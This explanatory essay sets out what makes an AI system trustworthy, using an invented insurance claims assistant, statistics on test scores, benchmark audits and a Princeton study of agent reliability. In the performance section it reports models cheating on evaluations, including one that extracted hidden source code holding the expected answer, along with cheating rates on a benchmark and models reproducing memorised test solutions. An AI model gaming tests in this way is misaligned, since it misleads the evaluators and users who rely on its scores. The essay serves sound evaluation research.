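# What makes an AI system trustworthy: performance, stability, verifiability and explainability

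## Trust, trustworthiness and the four requirements

An AI system is trustworthy for a task when there are good grounds for relying on it under stated conditions. This matters when people give a program work whose failure would harm them, such as scoring a loan applicant or deciding an insurance claim. Four requirements provide much of the basis for relying on a system. Performance means that the system does the task well. Stability means that it behaves the same way when a case recurs or changes trivially. Verifiability means that people who do not already trust the system can check its outputs and behaviour. Explainability means that they can learn the true reasons for its outputs in a form they understand.

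The word "trustworthy" was used in computing before it was applied to AI. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces it to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report of the US National Academies, and to Bill Gates's memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to Microsoft's staff in January 2002. By Wing's account, the word came to stand for a set of overlapping properties of hardware and software: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. AI systems need a longer list, partly because they can be brittle in ways that surprise their users. Graffiti on a stop sign can make an image classifier misclassify it, and a little noise added to an image of a benign skin lesion can make a classifier label it malignant. Wing therefore adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical use, and closes her list with "others, yet to be identified". Governments,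 standards bodies and academics have since drawn up many such lists. Understanding what these lists describe requires separating trust from the grounds for it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when they would lose something if it failed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes trustworthiness as whether that reliance is justified for the intended use. This depends on the system and on what anyone can find out about it, so people may trust a shoddy program or leave a trustworthy one unused.

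*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, starting from a sociological definition of trust between people: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does. A loan officer who uses a machine-made credit score, for example, can trust it only if the officer sees a risk that the applicant will default. Asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The paper sorts the seven datasets of ERASER, a benchmark for explanations in language processing, by how much effort each task demands of a reader and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Only two or three ranked high enough on both to be suitable for studying trust.

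Reliance, by contrast, is conduct. An insurance adjuster whose employer orders her to use a program relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. Some writers think trust requires more than willing reliance on a system whose failure would do harm. Jacovi and Miller themselves use the word only for systems to which the user attributes intentions, and call the rest reliance. Purves, Sturm and Madock describe a dilemma in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. Existing accounts either limit trustworthiness to full agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or reduce it to mere reliability, which makes a good hammer trustworthy. The dispute bears on whether a machine can betray us, but it matters much less for weighing evidence, since a low error rate supports reliance equally whether or not the user attributes intentions to the system. That is a reason to keep the harm from failure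 in the definition of trust and leave out the attribution of intentions.

Trust may also have the wrong cause. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Suppose a program has both an attractive interface and an accurate model, and its users trust it because of the interface. Their trust is unwarranted, because it would survive the replacement of the model by a worse one. The definition suggests measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. This is hard to do in practice, because users need time and feedback to notice a change in the system, and their trust may stay the same for that reason alone. The aim is widely shared, however. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field,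 describes it as calibration, in which trust tracks a system's capabilities and so reduces the risk of both overtrust and mistrust.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and Miller use the word "contract" for whatever a person trusts a system to do. In their definition, a person H trusts a model M to keep a contract C if H believes M can keep C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. M is trustworthy with respect to C if it can in fact keep C.

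The choice of contract can change the verdict on one and the same model. Take a classifier that is right on half its cases, no better than a coin. It looks useless. But suppose its errors follow a pattern, so that it does well on one group of loan applicants and badly on another, and suppose an explanation reveals the pattern to the loan officer. She now knows when to follow the score and when to ignore it, although the classifier's overall accuracy has not moved. There are good grounds for relying on it under a narrow contract and none under a wide one. (Whether she ought to lend on that basis is another matter, and one of fairness.)

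A contract also includes its context. A medical classifier may do well on samples that resemble its training data but badly on samples with rare features, so it may fulfil its contract in one hospital and break it in another. Different people also hold the same system to different contracts. A loan officer worries about a default, while an applicant worries about being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher rate of interest on it. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) analysed publications on the subject and found that they differ over who does the trusting, what is trusted, on what basis, to what end and why. A claim that a system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete without the task and the people it applies to.

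Jacovi and Miller define trustworthiness as a capability, which a system may have even if nobody can know that it does. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards organizations, instead defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Purves and colleagues likewise count publicly provided evidence among the features of a trustworthy system. If evidence is part of the definition, an untested system that would perform very well is not yet trustworthy, and it may become so without any change to the system. This sounds odd, but it is a better usage than Jacovi and Miller's because people deciding whether to rely on a system have only the evidence to go on.

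Jacovi and Miller argue that a person may trust a model because its reasoning matches the person's idea of good reasoning (intrinsic trust) or because it has behaved well under evaluation (extrinsic trust). Similarly, a doctor may earn trust by citing respectable studies for her claims or through a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires the person to understand the model's true reasoning and to have some prior idea of what good reasoning on the task would look like, so a layman gains no intrinsic trust from even a perfectly legible decision tree on a subject he knows nothing about. Extrinsic trust depends on trusting the evaluation, which means believing that the test cases resemble future cases and that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass. Explainability bears on intrinsic trust, evaluations measure performance and stability, and verifiability determines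 whether an outsider can confirm any of this.

### An invented claims assistant

An invented example, with invented figures, makes the requirements easier to compare. An insurer uses a claims assistant made up of a language model and the software around it. The assistant reads a claim and the customer's policy, decides whether the policy covers the claim, and cites the clause it relies on. The insurer has 500 past claims for which it knows the right decision.

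A contract for the assistant might be that, on claims like the past 500, it reaches the decision the policy requires and cites the clause that requires it. Its trustworthiness also depends heavily on how the organization uses it, such as whether an adjuster reads each rejection before it goes out. Singh and Mayer even argue, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, that nobody can judge the trustworthiness of an AI implementation in isolation from the organization that applies it.

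### The four requirements

Performance is how often, or how well, the system does its task on cases like those it will meet. For the assistant, it is the share of claims it decides correctly, which we can estimate from the 500 past claims to the extent that future claims resemble them. Performance is a property of a deployed system and a population of cases, so a single decision can be right or wrong but has no rate. A model on its own has no score until someone puts it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test, and a different harness may produce a different score.

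Stability is how little the system's behaviour changes when a case recurs or changes in ways that should not matter. The insurer might submit the same claim twice, or reorder the customer's sentences, and see whether the decision stays the same. Stability is therefore a property of a system across several runs, not of a single output. Which changes should not matter depends on the task. In Wing's example, a program that identifies cars on the road should give the same answer when a car has a dent in its side, but a program for quality control on the production line should not. Stability also differs from robustness, which ISO/IEC define as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Suppose the assistant decided as many claims correctly after they were reworded, but not the same ones. Its level of performance would be unchanged, but some customers would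 have received a different decision because of their wording.

Verifiability is how far someone who does not already trust the system can check a claim about it or about one of its outputs. Strictly, it is a property of claims, and it depends on the checker, the person or program that accepts or rejects them. Output verification means checking one answer after the system has given it, for example when an adjuster reads the cited clause in the policy. System verification means establishing what a system will do over a whole range of inputs, or what it did in a past case. To verify behavior over a range of inputs, the checker needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "the assistant never cites a clause that is absent from the customer's policy". To verify a past case, the checker needs a record of what went into the assistant, which version was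 running and what came out. The record must also be checkable, since a log that the insurer could rewrite would persuade only those who already trusted the insurer.

Explainability is how far someone can give the reasons for an output truthfully and in a form its audience can use. It depends on both the process that produced the output and the people who receive the explanation, so one decision may have an adequate explanation for an engineer and none for the customer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually produced the output. A language model can also write out its steps or reasons, including what engineers call its chain of thought, but this stated reasoning is itself an output and may not be faithful. The clause that the assistant cites may support the decision and yet have played no part in it. Definitions differ on whether that would be a fault. Wing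 asks whether an explanation that a human can understand would justify the outcome, and a good justification found afterwards might pass that test. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and so requires faithfulness. It uses a separate term, interpretability, for the meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose.

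These properties belong to a particular system, and AI systems change. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats retraining as intrinsic to AI systems and argues that two systems are the same only if they perform the same function and meet the same criteria of trustworthiness at compatible levels. Even if one rejects this account, the insurer would need to measure the assistant again after replacing its model, because the score on the 500 claims applies only to the old version.

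### How the official lists divide the field

No standard consists of exactly these four requirements. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI named seven: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Jacovi and Miller list these with the factors under each. NIST also has seven characteristics, but not the same ones: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, with harmful bias managed. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists six requirements, and Pu and colleagues use eight groups, which they acknowledge are not mutually exclusive.

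The four requirements turn up in most of these lists, under other names and in other company.

| List | Performance | Stability | Verifiability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | accuracy, within technical robustness and safety | reliability and reproducibility, under the same heading | auditability, within accountability | within transparency |
| NIST | within "valid and reliable" | within "valid and reliable" | no heading of its own | "explainable and interpretable" |
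| ISO/IEC | accuracy | reliability, robustness | part of the definition of trustworthiness | not listed, though transparency is |
| Wing | accuracy | robustness | a method for establishing other properties | interpretability/explainability |
| Kowald and colleagues | robustness and accuracy, as one item | the same item | no item of its own | transparency and explainability, as one item |
| Pu and colleagues | within validity, reliability, robustness and truthfulness | the same group | audits, within accountability and governance | within transparency and interpretability |

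Verifiability has the least settled place among the four requirements. ISO/IEC includes it in the definition of trustworthiness, Wing treats it as a method, and the EU group treats it as one part of accountability. *Trustworthy AI* (Dignum and Giannotti, 2021) is unusual in naming verifiability and explainability side by side as properties that help to make a system "justifiably trustworthy". The disagreement is understandable, because verifiability concerns what people can establish about the other properties, and there is a dispute over whether the four requirements reduce to fewer.

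The lists also differ in how their items combine. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition and the base for the other characteristics, and calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Yet it also says that all seven rarely apply in one setting and that some will matter more than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the weakest ones set the limit. NIST lists guidance on the tradeoffs among the characteristics as future work. It is also revising the framework as a whole, and *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The characteristics remain in place for now, and NIST intends to use them in a profile for operators of critical infrastructure.

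Purves and colleagues object that the people who draw up such lists have all failed to explain why meeting the criteria makes a system worthy of trust. There is at least the beginning of an answer for the four requirements. Performance and stability concern how the system will behave, while verifiability and explainability concern how anyone could know how it will behave. Purves and colleagues' own analysis includes competence and public evidence, which correspond roughly to performance and verifiability. It also includes responsiveness to the morally salient facts of the decision, which has no counterpart among the four requirements.

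The four requirements do not cover fairness, privacy, security or accountability, so the claims assistant could meet all four and still fail on each of these. If a clause in the policy treats some customers unjustly, the assistant will apply it accurately and consistently, with a correct citation. The records that allow an auditor to verify past decisions also contain customers' private information, which someone may try to steal. When the assistant rejects a valid claim, the four requirements do not determine who must answer for the error or compensate the customer.

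## Performance: what a test score supports

A test score is an estimate of how well a system can be expected to perform on future cases, based on a sample of cases whose right answers are known. We can't observe the system's performance directly because most of the cases it will meet haven't come up yet.

### The score as an estimate

Suppose the insurer runs its claims assistant on the 500 past claims and the assistant decides 460 of them correctly. (These figures are invented, like the assistant.) The score is 92%. Another 500 claims would have given a slightly different score, and a confidence interval shows how much of a difference to expect from the luck of the draw. For a proportion, a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With p for the observed share of successes, n for the number of cases, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

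(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.92 and n = 500, the centre is 91.7% and the margin is 2.4 points, so the interval runs from about 89.3% to 94.1%. If the insurer drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. For 20 right answers out of 20, it gives 100% with no margin, whereas Wilson's interval runs from 84% to 100%.

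Small differences between products' test scores are often weak evidence that one product is better. If a rival assistant decided 470 of another 500 claims correctly, or 94%, the difference between the two assistants' scores could easily be luck. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks for language models, includes statistical comparison among its eight recommendations for this reason.

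The interval accounts only for chance in sampling the test claims. To conclude that the assistant decides claims well, the insurer also needs test claims that resemble future ones, correct grading, and a test that measures the intended skill. The insurer cannot tell from the interval whether any of these is missing.

### Whether the sample matches the use

A system's success rate is an average over different kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is, so it can change even when the system doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on how the company's researchers use coding agents, estimates that the agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the software that serves models to users. Those agents would score about 74% on a test with nine monitoring tasks for every serving task, and about 30% if the proportions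 were reversed.

The insurer's sample could mislead in the same way. A wet winter may bring more flood claims than the past 500 contained. The insurer also chose claims for which it knew the right decision, and it is more likely to know this for simple claims, or for claims that somebody disputed and reviewed. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that a collection of brain scans may contain far more patients with Alzheimer's disease than healthy people, because people rarely have a scan without a reason. Lopsided samples can also give a useless system a high score. If nine claims in ten are valid, a program that approves everything scores 90%, so the insurer should look at the success rates on valid and invalid claims separately.

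Because benchmarks need known answers, the field is biased towards tasks that a program can mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks therefore overstate the length of the tasks AI can handle in real work, which is messier. Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provide some support for this. METR has added more open-ended tasks to its suite, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Naam's evidence comes from inside OpenAI and Google, and it probably also has a sampling problem, since employees choose which tasks to give to an agent.

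### Whether the grading is right

Errors in the answer key can make a test score as unreliable as a small sample can. Suppose the insurer had recorded the wrong decision for 15 of its 500 claims. Depending on which claims those were, the assistant's true number of correct decisions could be anything from 445 to 475, or 89% to 95%, which is a wider range than the confidence interval.

Errors on this scale occur in the tests that AI companies use to compare their models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, writes a change, and passes only if the changed code passes every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed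 each problem, and the reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% is a share of the difficult problems that OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Because the audit looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail, it was more likely to find tests that reject right answers than tests that accept wrong ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

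OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI audited that benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working from AI agents' investigations judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the whole set, gives 15–24%, but it counts only tasks that a model cannot solve fairly.

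Some tests in SWE-bench Pro lower scores by demanding unstated details, which fails correct solutions, while others raise scores by checking too little, which passes incomplete ones. The engineers gave checking too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Adding a fixed allowance for bad questions can't correct such a score.

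### Whether the test measures the intended skill

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Even if the sample is representative and the answer key is perfect, a system may succeed by a method that has little to do with the skill being tested. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The best-known medical case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on similar data and investigated what the networks had learned. The positive and negative images often came from different hospitals or collections, so a network could do well by recognizing where an image came from, for instance from text markers near the image's edge. The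 networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but much worse on images from new hospitals.

A thought experiment in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) shows why the ordinary test did not reveal this. Someone learns the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck comes with a small blue line, and she may conclude that the word means "blue line". She would then score 100% on test pictures with the same lines but fail on every truck if the lines were removed. The paper conjectures that deep learning generally picks up such "false structures". That claim is much stronger than the example can support, but the example does establish that a test cannot distinguish a skill from a shortcut if both give the same answers on every test case.

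A language model that saw a test question and its answer in training can reproduce the answer without being able to solve the problem. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about SWE-bench Verified over as many as 15 turns, and all three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem statements for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. SWE-bench Pro suffered less from memorization. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

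These faults are common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and lists construct validity, contamination of training data and gaming among the recurring problems. The insurer can look for shortcuts by testing the assistant on claims that arrived after the model's training ended, and by removing features that should be irrelevant, such as a solicitor's letterhead. It should also remember that the 92% covers only the assistant's decisions, and not whether it cited the clause that requires each decision, which is the other half of its contract.

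### How much the set-up contributes

Two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how much of a score can come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that earlier work remained available. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

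OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation became too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in attributing the low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

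Both of Astra's scores are valid, but for different purposes. The Standard harness is appropriate for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness better predicts what a customer will get from a product with those features. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had itself set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol earned in the Standard harness.

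The harness also affects scores outside puzzle games. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Changing the harness can even change which model scores higher. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks with email, calendars and receipts. A harness can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that models tied when the harness took every critical step for them, but scored differently when they had to make the decisions themselves. An insurer should therefore test the assistant in the harness it intends to use, and test it again if that harness changes.

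The scoring rule is part of the set-up too. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

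| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as successes is the hardest choice to defend, since an assistant that found the old decision in the claim file would score well on past claims but have nothing to copy on a new one. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Cheating also affects comparisons between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus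 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Those rates may not carry over to other tests, but if graders miss the cheating, two models with equal scores may have quite different skills.

### Calibration

Many systems can attach a confidence to each answer. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant states 99% confidence on 400 of the 500 claims and 90% on the other 100. It decides 380 of the 400 correctly (95%) and 80 of the 100 (80%), so the total is still 460. Its average stated confidence is 97.2% and its success rate is 92%, so it is overconfident by about five percentage points. The gap is wider on the claims where it stated 90% confidence.

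The insurer could correct for this by reading "99%" as 95% and "90%" as 80%. The corrected figures would be useful because the 100 less confident claims, a fifth of the total, contain 20 of the 40 errors, so an adjuster who reviewed only those claims could catch half of the mistakes. An assistant that stated 92% confidence on every claim would be perfectly calibrated on this sample but would not show her which claims to check. Calibration therefore has to come with some ability to tell hard cases from easy ones. Measured calibration is also an estimate, like any other score. The Wilson interval for 80 out of 100 runs from about 71% to 87%, and a change in the kinds of claim that customers send can make the correction wrong.

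### The next single case

If the test was sound, the insurer should expect about 800 wrong decisions in the next 10,000 claims, and the interval for that expected number is roughly 590 to 1,070. This estimate is enough for setting money aside for appeals, but it is much less useful to an adjuster handling a single claim.

The 92% is an average over all the claims, and the assistant's accuracy on claims like hers may be different. Suppose all 40 errors concerned a clause on water damage that came up in only 50 of the claims. The assistant decided 10 of those 50 correctly and made no mistakes on the other 450. If her claim involves water damage, 20% is a far better guide than 92%. She could consider only burst pipes, or burst pipes in rented flats, but each narrower group contains fewer past claims and so gives a less certain rate. Eventually, no past claim shares everything relevant with hers.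 The assistant's stated confidence has the same problem, because a calibrated 95% is also the success rate of a group, in which one in twenty decisions is wrong.

Running the test once also doesn't show whether the assistant would decide her claim the same way twice. Google DeepMind built a test for this, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

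## Stability: the same behaviour when a case is repeated or changed

The insurer can check whether its assistant decides a claim the same way each time by submitting the 500 past claims several times. This tests only one of at least five properties that people call stability. These properties differ in what changes between runs, and a system may have some but not others.

| What changes | A measure of stability |
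|---|---|
| Nothing: the same case runs again | share of cases with the same result in every run |
| The wording, in ways that should not matter | share of results that change, less the share that change on a plain rerun |
| The input, which someone has chosen to cause an error | smallest change that alters the result, or an attacker's success rate for a given effort |
| The kind of cases that come in | success rate on the new cases compared with the old |
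| The training data, slightly | largest change in error on any case after removing one training example |

All five concern the system's results. A system can also keep its decision and change its explanation, which is a separate fault.

### The same claim five times

Two assistants can both be right 92% of the time and still differ greatly when the insurer repeats its test. Suppose one always fails on the same 40 of the 500 claims. Over five runs, it decides the other 460 correctly every time. Suppose the second has an 8% chance of error on each claim in each run, independent of the other runs. Its chance of deciding a given claim correctly five times in a row is 0.92⁵, or about 65.9%, so it would decide only about 330 claims correctly every time.

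The insurer's own assistant falls between the two. In five runs of all 500 claims (these figures are also invented), it makes 2,300 right decisions out of 2,500, which is again 92%, and it decides 400 claims (80%) correctly every time. The other 100 claims account for 300 right decisions and 200 wrong ones. The assistant decides each of these claims correctly at most four times, so the 300 right decisions must come from at least 75 claims that it gets right in some runs and wrong in others. At least 15% of the customers could therefore have received a different decision if the insurer had run the assistant again.

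When errors vary from run to run, the insurer can try to correct them by running each claim five times and taking the majority decision. The result depends on how the 300 right decisions are spread across the 100 claims. If each of the 100 claims came out right three times in five, the vote would correct every error. If 50 came out right four times and the other 50 only twice, the vote would get those last 50 wrong, and the score would fall to 90%.

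The variation comes from random sampling and from rounding. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how likely it is to draw a less probable word, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of zero wherever a model allowed it, and the results still varied. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards.

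### The same claim in other words

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for testing whether rewording affects decisions. Suppose the insurer rewords every claim without changing the facts, and 10% of the decisions change. The rewording may have had no effect, because the five runs above imply that between 6% and 12% of decisions would differ between two runs of the unchanged claims. To find out, the insurer has to run both versions several times and check whether decisions differ more often between versions than between runs of the same version.

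Rabanser and colleagues use a simpler measure. They divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. This detects an overall fall in performance but misses losses on some tasks that are offset by gains on others. The measure also requires paraphrases that keep the meaning. If a reworded task has lost a detail, the agent's failure is only weak evidence that it is unstable.

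### A study of reliability in agents

The rewording test is one part of a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, the broadest attempt so far to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps. The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control define reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency (the same behaviour under the same conditions), robustness (continuing to work well when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches how often the system succeeds) and safety (limited harm when something fails).

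They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. τ-bench supplied 26 customer-service tasks at a simulated airline, which were left from a set of 50 after other researchers found errors in 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. They made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the data that tools returned, such as from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used GPT-4o to check the record of its actions for broken rules.

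This produced twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, which range as follows across the 15 agents.

| Dimension | Metric | What the score reflects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | same success or failure in all five runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | types of action | similar mix of actions in each run | 0.77–0.90 |
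| Consistency | order of actions | similar sequence in each run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | resources | steady cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | faults | accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | environment | accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | prompt | accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | calibration | confidence close to the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
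| Predictability | discrimination | chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | squared gap between confidence and result, taken from 1 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | harm | mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

In this reference, stability covers only consistency and robustness. Predictability belongs with calibration, and safety concerns how much damage an error does. The study did not examine deliberate attacks or retraining, and it touched on new kinds of case only through the changes of format.

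Its main finding is that gains in capability do not automatically bring reliability. The agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely changed on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

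The tracker's figures qualify this finding slightly. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, but mainly because more accurate agents tend to score higher for predictability. The most accurate agent scored 0.77 for consistency, barely more than the 0.76 scored by an agent that got only 27.6% of its tasks right. The finding therefore holds more strongly for stability than for reliability as a whole.

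Agents coped well with tools that crashed but struggled with casually worded requests, especially on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead an agent to run a different search. When a task was repeated, they tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often more consistent than larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

The metric for outcomes gives an agent a score of (2p̂ − 1)² on each task, where p̂ is the fraction of its five runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all agree, even if they all fail, and close to 0 if they split almost evenly. This helps to explain why the least accurate agent scored 0.80 while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55, the lowest of all. The metric is therefore not entirely independent of accuracy, although the group describes its metrics that way. Among the invented assistants, the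 one that always fails on the same claims would score 1, the one with independent errors about 0.76, and the insurer's own between 0.81 and 0.90.

This formula corrects an earlier one. In February 2026, when the study was a preprint covering 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper* that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Four readers noticed that the original formula gave zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, so the old figures were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share is arguably more useful to a buyer, but it isn't comparable with the new scores. For the final version, the group also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through copies on public websites.

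The group tested each benchmark in only one harness, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Several stronger models have also come out since May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is always consistent, so a capable enough system would be reliable. But they point out that no agent is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that two equally accurate agents that fall short of it can fail in quite different patterns. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they estimate that these patterns would stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They concede that a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt progress will be that steady because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

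### Inputs chosen to cause failure

A customer who wants a claim approved may look for the one phrasing in a thousand that misleads the assistant. Average accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle such a customer.

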